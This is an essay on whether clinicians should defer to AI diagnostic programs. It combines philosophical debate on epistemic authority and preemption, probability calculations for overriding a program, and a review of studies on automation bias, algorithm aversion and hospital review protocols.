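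Constantin and Grundmann's paper, also called *Epistemic Authority*, defends a limited form of preemption that partly answers this objection. When you learn what an authority believes, you usually also get good reason to think she has evaluated *your* evidence better than you did, so you should stop relying on that evidence directly. This is plausible for evidence you and the authority share. A program that has processed the same image may well have made better use of the spot's shape and brightness than the radiologist did. But it hasn't evaluated the patient's surgical history, so this argument gives her no reason to ignore that history.

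Jäger raised another objection in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), which concerns people who already agree with the authority. Suppose a doctor suspects a bleed because the patient has had a bad fall, and a specialist then says there is one. On Zagzebski's view, the doctor should now believe there is a bleed only because the specialist does. Katherine Dormandy argues that the specialist's verdict and the fall together support the belief better than the verdict alone.

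Defenders of preemption reply that this may count the same reason twice, since the specialist probably knew about the fall. Jäger answers that the specialist's agreement, though based partly on the fall, is a further fact that can add support. That is true, but it doesn't show that the fall adds anything to the verdict of a specialist who has already considered it. Lackey's earlier *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* leaves room for such cases by arguing that we shouldn't always replace our reasons with an authority's or always add the two together.

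In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, Keren accepts preemption but rejects the track-record argument for it. Unlike an investor, who must either sell shares or keep them, someone deciding what to believe can also suspend judgement. By suspending judgement in some cases where you disagree with the expert, you can end up with fewer false beliefs than the expert has.

### Can a program be an authority?

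Rico Hauswald has argued that some AI systems may count as *artificial epistemic authorities*. On Hauswald's view, an authority must be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge, but doesn't need beliefs. Lange agrees in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), arguing that some AI systems intuitively seem to serve as authorities already, so we should reject theories that require an authority to have beliefs. This argument won't persuade anyone who doesn't share the intuition.

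Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues against Hauswald that language models can't be authorities if they can't take responsibility or be held accountable. Accountability matters when something has gone wrong, but a doctor can't use it to judge how likely an output is to be correct.

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that AI systems cannot be experts because they lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires. According to *New Publication*, a summary from IBME, an ethics institute in Zurich, they think AI can have at most a weak authority in certain contexts. In their view, a person who successfully makes a system part of her work forms a *hybrid agent* with it, and this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. Patients might reasonably think of a radiologist and her software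 this way. The idea helps the radiologist less, because she is part of the hybrid and still has to decide what to do when her reading conflicts with the program's.

Lange thinks the usual objections to preemption are even stronger for AI. People who know a program has an excellent record may assume that it already accounts for their reasons. Its output may also lack the hesitation that, in a human expert, would warn them of a mistake. And if they drop their own reasons, they may get only an output, with no reasons to replace them.

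Lange therefore defends a total evidence view. A user should normally defer to an AI system that qualifies as an authority, but withhold or reconsider that deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system. A program tested on adults' scans, for example, may not work on a baby's.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, such as repeated false alarms from one scanner.
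- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider, such as the patient's operation last year.

These conditions make a useful checklist, but the rule is closer to preemption than you would expect from its name. If none of the four applies, the user defers to the system. If one does apply, the rule doesn't determine how far the user should depart from the system's output. A recurring error might make an output slightly less credible or worthless.

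Lange also concludes that few current systems will easily qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system needs sustained accuracy in its domain, a way for people to keep checking its reliability, and a way for users to notice when one of the four conditions applies. Narrow programs for medical imaging can come close if they have undergone rigorous clinical validation and give clinicians a way to question odd results. A more accurate model would do better on the first requirement but not necessarily on the other two. Regulatory clearance doesn't guarantee even the first, since the two weaker programs in Stockholm were also cleared.

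### The scan case in odds

We can compare the two views by working out how likely a bleed is when the doctor and the program disagree. Suppose 10% of patients have a bleed, the program has a sensitivity of 90%, the doctor has a sensitivity of 80%, and both have a specificity of 90%.

It is easiest to do this with odds. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. To update the odds, we multiply them by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more common a result is among patients with a bleed than among those without one:

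odds after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio

The program flags 90% of bleeds and 10% of healthy scans, so the ratio for a flag is 9. A flag therefore raises the odds of a bleed from 1:9 to 1:1, a 50% chance. If the doctor has independently read the scan as normal, we multiply these new odds by the ratio for her reading. She calls 20% of bleeds and 90% of healthy scans normal, so that ratio is 2/9, which makes the odds 2:9 and the chance about 18%. If she has independently read the scan as abnormal, the ratio is 80% divided by 10%, or 8, and the chance is about 89%.

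"Independently" means here that the doctor is no more likely than usual to miss the bleeds that the program misses, or to raise a false alarm where it does. On that assumption, 1,000 patients divide as follows:

| Program | Doctor | With a bleed | Without a bleed | Chance of a bleed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Abnormal | 72 | 9 | 89% |
| Flag | Normal | 18 | 81 | 18% |
| No flag | Abnormal | 8 | 81 | 9% |
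| No flag | Normal | 2 | 729 | 0.3% |

The program is correct for 900 patients and the doctor for 890. By Jäger's standard, this difference is too small to make the program an authority. But the track-record argument requires only a better record, so it implies that the doctor should always follow the program.

The doctor and the program disagree about 188 of the 1,000 patients, and the program is right about 99 of those. If the doctor had to treat every disagreement the same way, she should side with the program, but she can see which kind of disagreement each one is. When the program flags a scan that she thinks is normal, she is right 81 times out of 99. When she suspects a bleed and the program flags nothing, the program is right 81 times out of 89. If she trusts her own reading in the first case and the program in the second, she is right about 963 of the 1,000 patients, far more than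 either gets right alone.

Mixing in her own opinion therefore *improves* on the better judge's record. Raz's argument works under its assumption that no other relevant information is available, but reviewers usually have some, even if it is only how common bleeds are and which kinds of mistake each reader makes.

The table also illustrates Keren's point about suspending judgement. If the doctor forms a belief only when she and the program agree, she has 812 beliefs and 11 of them are false, an error rate of 1.4% compared with the program's 10%. She can then get another opinion or another scan for the remaining 188 patients. A judge with a risk score can't put off the decision in this way, because the defendant has to be either detained or released in the meantime.

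All of this depends on the doctor reading the scan for herself. If she writes "abnormal" whenever she sees a flag, her agreement leaves the chance of a bleed at 50%. Suppose she copies half of the flags and reads the other flagged scans independently. She then calls 90% of the flagged bleeds abnormal, but also 55% of the false alarms, so her agreement raises the chance to only 62%. Her disagreement still lowers it to 18%, because she disagrees only when she has read the scan. Someone who later sees both results should therefore give more weight to her disagreement than to her agreement.

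Preemption gives the right answer when the doctor copies the program. Once we know the program's output, her opinion doesn't change the chance of a bleed, so we lose nothing by ignoring it. The same would be true of a doctor who read the scan herself, if the program had already used all her evidence at least as well as she could. The total evidence view gives the same answer in these cases, since it gives no weight to an opinion that adds no information. It also gives the right answer when her opinion does add information, as in the table, but preemption fails there.

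The best remaining argument for preemption is practical. To weigh evidence properly, the doctor has to judge how good and how independent her own reading is, and she may overestimate both. If she also trusted her own reading on the 89 unflagged scans that look abnormal to her, she would do worse than if she always followed the program. A hospital might therefore sensibly tell inexperienced staff to follow a good program except in a few specified situations, roughly as Lange's rule does.

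### When an override helps

Suppose a system answers a yes-or-no question correctly in *R* cases. A reviewer overrides *k* of its outputs, and the system was wrong in *w* of those. Since an override reverses the answer, it corrects *w* errors and spoils *k* − *w* correct outputs. The number of correct answers is now

*R* + *w* − (*k* − *w*) = *R* + 2*w* − *k*

This is greater than *R* only if *w* is more than half of *k*, so overriding raises accuracy only if the system is wrong in more than half of the cases the reviewer overrides.

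A reviewer with some ability to find a system's errors can still make the results worse by overriding it. Suppose the system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and she overrides it 80 times, correcting 30 errors and spoiling 50 correct outputs. That leaves 880 right, even though the system was wrong in 37.5% of the cases she chose and only 10% overall. She may remember the 30 corrections vividly, but neither she nor her employer can find out that her overrides made the results worse without a record of the overrides and what happened afterwards. Courts have particular trouble getting such a record.

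We can also use the formula to work out how strong a reason for an override has to be. If outputs like this one are right nine times out of ten, the reviewer needs evidence more than nine times as likely to turn up when the system is wrong as when it is right. A vague impression that the patient looks well usually won't be that strong, but a surgical clip exactly where the program has marked a bleed probably is.

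How much weight an output deserves depends on how reliable that kind of output is, rather than on the system's overall accuracy. In the table, a flag is right only half the time, so a contrary reading by the doctor is enough to make a bleed unlikely. When the program flags nothing, it is right 810 times out of 820, or 81 times for every mistake. An "abnormal" reading by the doctor is only eight times as common among patients with a bleed as among those without one, which isn't nearly enough to make a bleed likely.

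So far we have counted all errors as equally bad, which few doctors would accept. If the doctor overrides the 99 flags on scans she reads as normal, she removes 81 false alarms but misses 18 bleeds. This does more harm than good if missing a bleed is more than 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm. It surely is in an emergency department, at least when a false alarm leads only to another look at the scan. The doctor can therefore believe there is probably no bleed and still have good reason to check again. In Stockholm, checking the best program's flags could have caught 17 bleeds that the on-call radiologist had missed.

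Many recommendations involve more than two options. Pozzi and colleagues imagine a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. In their example, a program recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the experienced Dr Parker would give no treatment and monitor the patient closely. A short course of blood thinners is also possible, so the program and Dr Parker could both be wrong. In cases like this, overriding the program helps only if the reviewer's choice is right more often than the program's.

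It may be unclear what "right" means here. The patient is worried about blood thinners because of an earlier bad experience. If the program has no information about this, the worry falls under Lange's fourth condition, as a reason the system hasn't considered. But the patient's attitude to bleeding also helps determine which treatment is best for that patient, rather than merely being evidence about it. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that the doctor and the program may both be partly right in such a disagreement. Dr Parker can use the odds calculation to judge how likely a serious bleed is, but not how much risk the patient should accept.

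### A colleague with the same record

Suppose we replace the program with a second radiologist who also has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. If her readings are as independent of the doctor's as the program's were, every number in the table stays the same, even though she can vouch for her reading or betray somebody's trust. A doctor who gives her opinion more weight than the program's flag needs a reason other than those numbers.

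One possible reason is that the two advisers make different mistakes. A doctor and a colleague who trained in the same department may both mistake the same harmless calcium deposits for a bleed. Suppose the doctor shares 45 of the colleague's 90 false alarms, instead of the 9 expected if their mistakes were independent. The chance of a bleed when both suspect one then falls from 89% to 62%. When only the colleague suspects one, the chance rises from 18% to 29%. The doctor therefore learns less from agreement with a colleague who makes similar mistakes, and more from disagreement. A program may give a more independent opinion, unless its developers trained it on labels from radiologists who make the same mistakes.

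The colleague may also have used different evidence from the program. If she has read the patient's notes and still thinks the spot is blood, she has already allowed for the old operation. If the program has processed only the image, its output doesn't account for the operation, and the doctor should adjust for it. The doctor can also tell the colleague what she has noticed and ask again. The colleague's second answer may be much more informative than her first, whereas many programs would produce the same mark again.

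The program's past accuracy may also be a better or worse guide to the present case than the colleague's. A program may do worse after the hospital buys a new scanner, and a colleague may do worse at the end of a night shift. Hospitals can often get test results for a program but may have no comparable figures for individual radiologists. This difference in evidence can justify giving the program more weight, even if the colleague is just as accurate.

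Lackey gives an example of a different limit on deference. Matilda, a cancer specialist, has been away when a patient's test results arrive. A very competent colleague tells her that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer but has no time to explain why. Lackey accepts that Matilda can know the diagnosis in this way, but thinks she shouldn't flatly assert it to the patient, because an expert who asserts a diagnosis must be able to answer questions about it. A doctor who knows only that a reliable program has produced a diagnosis is in the same position. She may have enough reason to believe it and still need to look at the results herself before she tells the patient.

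Only Keren's defence of preemption draws a sharp line between the colleague and the program. Keren holds that trusting people means seeing a reason not to take certain precautions against them. If you trust a babysitter, you see a reason not to fill the house with cameras, and if you trust a speaker, you see a reason not to weigh all your other evidence as a precaution. Someone who says "trust me" can't then complain that you did so without checking. A program that marks a scan doesn't invite trust in this way, so its user has no such reason to put her own evidence aside.

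Keren also thinks that we can believe something on a person's authority only if we are justified in thinking that the person has good reasons for it. Being less likely to be wrong than we are isn't enough. Suppose Al knows almost nothing about a question and Sue, a second-year student, knows slightly more. If Sue is still very likely to be wrong, Al isn't justified in adopting her opinion. A program's good record can show that its outputs are likely to be true, but it is doubtful that the program has reasons of its own for them.

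If Keren is right, a doctor may sometimes have a reason not to double-check a colleague, and that reason wouldn't apply to a program. But it concerns how to treat the colleague and doesn't make the colleague's reading more likely to be correct. It also seems a poor reason not to recheck the scan when a patient may be bleeding.

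## How reviewers respond to advice from machines and from people

If a program and a colleague are equally accurate, have seen the same evidence and make equally independent mistakes, their opinions deserve the same weight. Reviewers may still favour one simply because it is a program or a person. They may also accept wrong advice from either and make a mistake they wouldn't have made alone. Psychologists and medical researchers have run experiments on both problems, many of them with doctors.

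### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Research on automation bias began in aviation. *Black Box Warning* recounts that autopilots didn't end crashes, partly because crews became complacent and imperfect automatic guidance made their decisions worse. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named automation bias in the 1990s. It can lead to two kinds of mistake. A *commission error* is acting on a wrong output, as when a radiologist reports a bleed because the program marked a calcium deposit. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system didn't flag it.

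Similar mistakes occurred in medicine. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which, in a quarter of cases, clinicians accepted an automatic reading of a heart tracing that wrongly diagnosed an irregular rhythm. In a tenth of cases, they gave unnecessary drugs. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite a 2012 review in which clinicians abandoned a correct judgement after receiving wrong advice in 6% to 11% of cases. In a later meta-analysis, wrong advice raised the chance of a wrong clinical decision by 26%.

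*Algorithm aversion* is reluctance to rely on an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than a person's. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015, after finding that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often avoided it, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. Other researchers reported the reverse, *algorithm appreciation*. People typically move about 30% of the way from their own estimate towards another person's advice, but in a 2019 study they moved about 45% of the way towards an algorithm's.

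The same reviewer can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion. She may prefer a colleague's advice to a program's and still accept the program's advice too often when it is wrong. Researchers can detect the aversion only by comparing her responses to the two advisers, and the automation bias only by giving her wrong advice from the program and seeing whether she rejects it.

### The same advice under different labels

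Real programs and colleagues make different mistakes, so researchers who want to isolate the effect of the advice's source give everyone identical advice and change only the label. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, did this with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them than radiologists do. Each participant saw eight X-rays, each with a short case history and some diagnostic advice. Human experts prepared all the advice, including wrong advice for two of each participant's cases. One condition attributed the advice to an AI system and the other to an experienced radiologist.

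The radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from AI, while the other physicians' ratings showed no significant difference. The stated source of the advice had no significant effect on the accuracy of either group's final diagnoses, which depended far more on whether the advice was right. Radiologists did 40% better with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians did 38% better. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice.

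These figures don't show how many mistakes the wrong advice caused, because nobody read the X-rays without advice, and some participants would have made the same mistakes alone. They do suggest that the radiologists' low opinion of AI advice did little to protect them when the advice was wrong.

Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, found that lay people responded more slowly to advice labelled as coming from AI than to advice labelled as coming from people. In their first experiment, 46 volunteers agreed or disagreed with advice about whether X-rays showed a broken bone. They took 90 milliseconds longer when the advice was attributed to "AI" rather than "other participants", but the label made no reliable difference to how often they agreed. They accepted 82% of the correct advice and 26% of the wrong advice.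 The delay appeared again in a second experiment, which attributed the human advice to expert radiologists.

To explain the delay, van Maanen and colleagues used a model in which a person gathers evidence for "agree" and for "disagree" until the evidence for one answer reaches a threshold. The model fitted best when the threshold was higher for AI advice than for human advice, but people gathered evidence equally fast for both. The volunteers seem to have been more cautious about AI advice without treating it as weaker evidence.

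In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) measured how much weight people give each adviser. Sixty lay volunteers played an assistant physician choosing between two illnesses. They learned one symptom and up to three earlier diagnoses by human or AI clinicians. The symptom and each diagnosis had a stated accuracy of 66.7%, so each was twice as likely to be right as wrong. A perfect reasoner would therefore double the odds of an illness for each piece of information that favours it.

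Zhong and colleagues estimated a weight for each source, where 1 means that people used it exactly as the odds require. Human advice had a weight of 1.00, AI advice 0.87 and the symptom 1.41. After AI advice, people therefore multiplied the odds by about 1.83 (2 to the power of 0.87) instead of 2. That would be correct for an adviser who is right 65% of the time, so they discounted the AI clinicians by about two percentage points of accuracy. They treated the symptom, which they had to interpret themselves, as if it were right 73% of the time.

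Zhong and colleagues interpret the extra weight volunteers gave to human advice as a social influence, though they admit that some volunteers may have doubted that the AI was as accurate as they were told. In a second study, in which the advisers varied in accuracy, volunteers did not give human advice extra weight, and they gave all the advice less weight than its accuracy warranted.

Larger effects tend to appear when researchers ask for opinions. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists rated psychological advice without knowing who had written it. They couldn't tell AI advice from expert advice, and on average they preferred the AI's. Yet about 94% preferred the advice they believed came from an expert. Some of them may have assumed that whatever they liked best came from an expert, so this figure may overstate their prejudice. The experiment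 in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* avoids this problem by assigning the labels "nurse", "AI nurse" and "ChatGPT". The label accounted for about 3% of the variation in how credible people found the advice, but only about 1% of the variation in whether they thought somebody should follow it.

*Trusting the AI rather than the expert?* reports an experiment about sport at the 2024 Olympics in which people were slightly more confident in their own assessments after reading information labelled "AI" than after reading information labelled "expert". The subject of the question also matters. In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) let 55 students choose whom to ask, and the students favoured AI for facts and people for social and moral matters. There seems to be no general preference for people or for machines, and where the label has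 an effect, it changes what people think of the advice more than what they do with it.

### Whether physicians catch wrong outputs

Observers often find a machine's decision more acceptable if a person has reviewed it. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants judged the fairness of decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants thought an algorithm's decisions were less fair than a human's. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally, except among Black liberals, for whom it only narrowed. Public approval therefore gives courts and hospitals little reason to check whether their reviewers catch errors.

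*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026, describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the physicians had access to error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

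Three assessors scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9% in the group given error-free recommendations and 73.3% in the group given some flawed ones, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Physicians put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group. Only half of that group's recommendations contained errors, so the effect on those cases was probably about twice as large as the average suggests. Physicians didn't have to use the recommendations, but about 70% of each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

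The physicians in that trial had to spot errors using their medical knowledge. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) instead gave physicians evidence against the system as they worked. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as "lowly sensitive". The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The drug worked no better in one group than in the other, so the classification was worthless.

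In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered either way, so the drug was useless. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100:

| Drug | Treated, "highly sensitive" | Treated, "lowly sensitive" | Rating for "highly sensitive" | Rating for "lowly sensitive" | Correct rating |
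|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 89% | 56% | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless | 78% | 37% | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments the physicians followed the labels and came to believe them. This may be partly because following the labels hid the evidence against them. With the effective drug, an average physician treated about 27 of the "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the others. About 19 of the "highly sensitive" patients would then recover, compared with about 14 of the others, only because fewer of the others had received the drug. To see that the labels were wrong, a physician had to compare recovery rates among treated patients only.

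This explanation doesn't work as well for the useless drug, since about 21 patients in each group recovered whatever the physician did. With that drug, physicians also needed to notice that untreated patients did just as well. Those who gave the drug more often tended to rate it more highly, which suggests they credited it with recoveries that would have happened anyway.

Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier study of internet volunteers, who weren't explicitly told that the labels came from AI. The physicians may therefore have been deferring to an official-looking classification rather than to a machine. They also knew nothing else about the disease, and nobody told them whether the system had passed any tests. It was reasonable for them to follow it at first, but their continued belief in it after 60 patients is harder to defend.

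Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The percentage matters because some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. The experts judged the images alone, then again two weeks later with estimates from a working program. These estimates were very accurate for about half of the images and substantially wrong for many of the rest.

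When the experts had unlimited time, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points with the program's help. But they followed the program across the 25% threshold to the wrong side in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), more often than they followed it to the correct side (29 assessments).

The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the program was right, so the rate among wrong outputs must be higher. But the experts never judged the images a second time without the program, and pathologists often disagree about such estimates. Some of the 38 changes might have happened anyway.

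On average, the experts moved about halfway from their first estimate towards the program's. Moving halfway would be sensible if the two estimates were independent and equally good, but the experts also moved towards bad estimates, by a smaller amount.

All of these studies used simulated cases, in which no patient could come to harm and the doctor couldn't examine anyone, order a test or ask a colleague. Doctors might take more care with real patients. The researchers also made wrong outputs very common. In the Pakistani trial, half of the recommendations were wrong. In a hospital where a program is nearly always right, doctors might lose the habit of checking and catch a smaller share of its errors. Simulations can show that wrong outputs mislead qualified people, but not how often this happens on a ward or how many patients it harms.

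### When support helps or changes nothing

In most studies that compare the two, clinicians do better with AI than without it. This was true of 76 of the 87 comparisons in the review by Strong and colleagues, though few studies tracked what happened to patients.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, specialists and trainees made 1,300 assessments of ear images, first alone and then with a program's recommendation. They corrected 384 of their initial errors and turned 46 correct diagnoses into wrong ones. Automation bias can explain at most 13 of those 46, because the program's recommendation was correct in the other 33.

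The clinicians initially disagreed with the program in 499 assessments. They switched to its answer in 395 of them, nearly always correctly. In the other 104, they rejected its recommendation, and their final diagnosis was right in only 33. A hospital that only wanted to prevent automation bias might have praised those rejections, even though most ended in a wrong diagnosis.

Doctors can also gain almost nothing from access to a good program. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 physicians access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, these physicians scored a median of 76%, compared with 74% for those who used only conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access evidently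 missed much of what the model could offer, whether because they doubted it or didn't know how to question it.

*From Tool to Teammate* reports a later trial of a version of ChatGPT customised for working with clinicians. The program raised clinicians' scores by 9.9 percentage points when it gave the first opinion and by 6.8 points when it gave the second. How people and programs work together may therefore matter as much as the program's own accuracy.

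*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compares clinical notes written in ordinary practice by physicians with and without a chatbot's help. The researchers could hardly tell the two sets apart and found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is evidence against wholesale copying from the chatbot, but it doesn't show how the physicians would have responded to a wrong assessment, and comparing whole sets of notes could miss copying in a few cases.

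### Explanations, training, time pressure and experience

Many designers expect explanations to help reviewers tell good outputs from bad ones. Strong and colleagues found 53 studies in which explanations or statements of uncertainty were prominent. In 38 of them, these features made outputs easier to interpret or diagnoses more accurate. But in 22, the format mattered, and some formats increased mental effort or encouraged people to rely on the program too much.

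Explaining a correct answer can help a doctor who would otherwise have missed it, and *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports this benefit in its title. But an explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed a case, then saw a language model's answer, and then its displayed reasoning. When the answer was misleading, seeing the reasoning didn't reduce the harm, though the study had too few such cases to measure the effect precisely.

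Dermatology experiments had suggested that experienced physicians resist misleading explanations better than lay people do. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* adds that physicians, too, deferred much more if they saw the explanation before forming their own view. Reviewers also defer more when an output is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

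The evidence on training is thinner. The *NEJM AI* trial shows that a 20-hour course in AI doesn't make physicians immune to automation bias. Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, therefore goes too far in taking the trial to show that training made no difference. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions other work suggesting that AI support helps more when doctors also receive training.

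Information about the particular output may help reviewers more than general warnings. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 trained physicians six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, and three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating from three other language models, shown with a coloured traffic light. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, but they saw both cues together, so the trial can't separate the effects. The traffic light is also automated, and it could be green for a wrong answer if the models make the same mistake.

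Time pressure appears to make people rely more on a program. Rosbach and colleagues gave their experts only ten seconds for half of the images. With this limit, the estimated weight of the program's advice rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of the expert's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The program's advice led experts to the wrong side of the threshold 19 times both with and without the limit. In those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. With so few cases, this difference is only suggestive.

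Experience makes reviewers somewhat less likely to follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. In the ear study, professors accepted 66% of the recommendations that contradicted them, while senior trainees accepted 84%. But greater resistance isn't always better judgement, since the professors' final diagnoses were right in only 11 of the 26 cases in which they rejected the program's answer.

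Confidence is a less dependable safeguard. The pathology experts who were more confident when judging alone relied on the program slightly less, but those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* reports a pilot study of general practitioners in which wrong AI advice about skin lesions lowered the share of correct diagnoses by 24 percentage points and raised the doctors' confidence by 5.7 points, so doctors may feel surer after adopting a wrong answer.

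### Telling reviewers to rely but not trust

Someone persuaded by Hatherley might tell doctors to rely on a program but not to trust it. That instruction concerns attitude, and none of these experiments tested it directly. But several measured attitudes as well as decisions, and the two often did not match.

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, asked 59 nurses and nine physicians to accept or reject an AI recommendation for each of 21 written cases and to rate their trust in it from 1 to 7. Ten of the recommendations were correct and 11 were wrong. The clinicians rated their trust in the wrong ones about 0.8 points lower, but still accepted them half the time (374 of 748 decisions). They rejected 16% of the correct ones. Overall, about 66% of their decisions were right,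 compared with 48% if they had accepted every recommendation.

The result means that a hospital can't assume its staff will reject wrong outputs just because their average trust in those outputs is low. But these averages don't prove that anybody accepted advice they distrusted, because the clinicians who accepted a wrong recommendation may have been the ones who trusted it.

Physicians' general views of AI seem to matter even less. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, neither physicians' attitudes to AI nor their views of the system's reliability predicted how closely their treatment followed the labels. Similarly, the radiologists in Gaube's experiment thought less of "AI" advice but were no better at resisting it.

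Reviewers can also feel warmly toward an AI program and still check its output carefully. *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports interviews with radiologists who use AI for chest X-rays. One of them, with 18 years' experience, said that "AI is like another friend helping me diagnose", but she also said that she investigates further if it flags an area she hadn't been concerned about. Several others described reading the X-ray first, consulting the program and then looking at the X-ray again. Interviews record only what people say they do, so finding out whether the radiologists always do this on a busy shift would require observing them.

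People can also follow advice for reasons unrelated to trust. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail decisions made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame for a mistake. A judge with this motive could agree that nobody should trust an algorithm and would still decide the same way.

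The instruction may still be worth giving, because it reminds reviewers that the program has made no commitment to them. But a doctor who fully accepts it could still accept wrong outputs, or reject correct ones out of suspicion. A hospital that wants its doctors to catch errors has to tell them what to do with an output, and then compare their decisions with what turns out to be true.

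## Review protocols for diagnostic systems

A radiologist who asks a colleague about a bright spot on a scan can expect the colleague to look properly, give reasons, and call back if the answer turns out wrong. A program has no commitment to do any of this, so a hospital that uses one needs procedures that give the same protection.

### What has to replace a colleague's word

Unlike a colleague, who can vouch for her reading of the scan in front of her, a program's makers can vouch at most for its results on the scans they tested. The hospital therefore has to test the program on its own scans and compare the outputs with the best available diagnosis. It has to repeat the test because the program's accuracy can fall without any visible change in its outputs.

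Such a test needs many scans. At Stockholm's rate of bleeding, 500 scans would include about 22 bleeds. A program that finds 90% of bleeds would catch about 20 of them, and one that finds two-thirds would catch about 15. That would probably be enough to identify a poor program, but not to reliably distinguish a program that finds 90% of bleeds from one that finds 80%, since the expected difference is only about two bleeds.

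The rate at which doctors agree with the program doesn't measure its accuracy if they can see its output, though hospitals may be tempted to track this rate because the software can log it automatically. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 online primary care visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. The clinicians could see the list, so the figure measures only agreement. To measure accuracy, the hospital needs later test results, or readings by doctors who haven't seen the output.

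A colleague who gives a careless second opinion has to answer for it, but a program can't, so a person must answer for the program's mistakes. If the hospital hasn't decided who that is, the radiologist can blame the program, the hospital can blame the program's makers, and the makers can blame the radiologist for not checking. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that clinicians can't transfer their accountability to a tool, which supports naming a person before anything goes wrong. It would be better to name two people. The radiologist can answer for her reading, but someone else should answer for the program's accuracy over time, because she can't tell from one night's scans whether it has become less accurate since last year.

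In the interviews for *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death*, one patient insisted that a computer's recommendation to implant a defibrillator wouldn't count as a second opinion. He considered it "just data", like the readings from a heart monitor or a blood test, and said a second opinion had to come from another person. Other patients in the study thought AI could give a second opinion.

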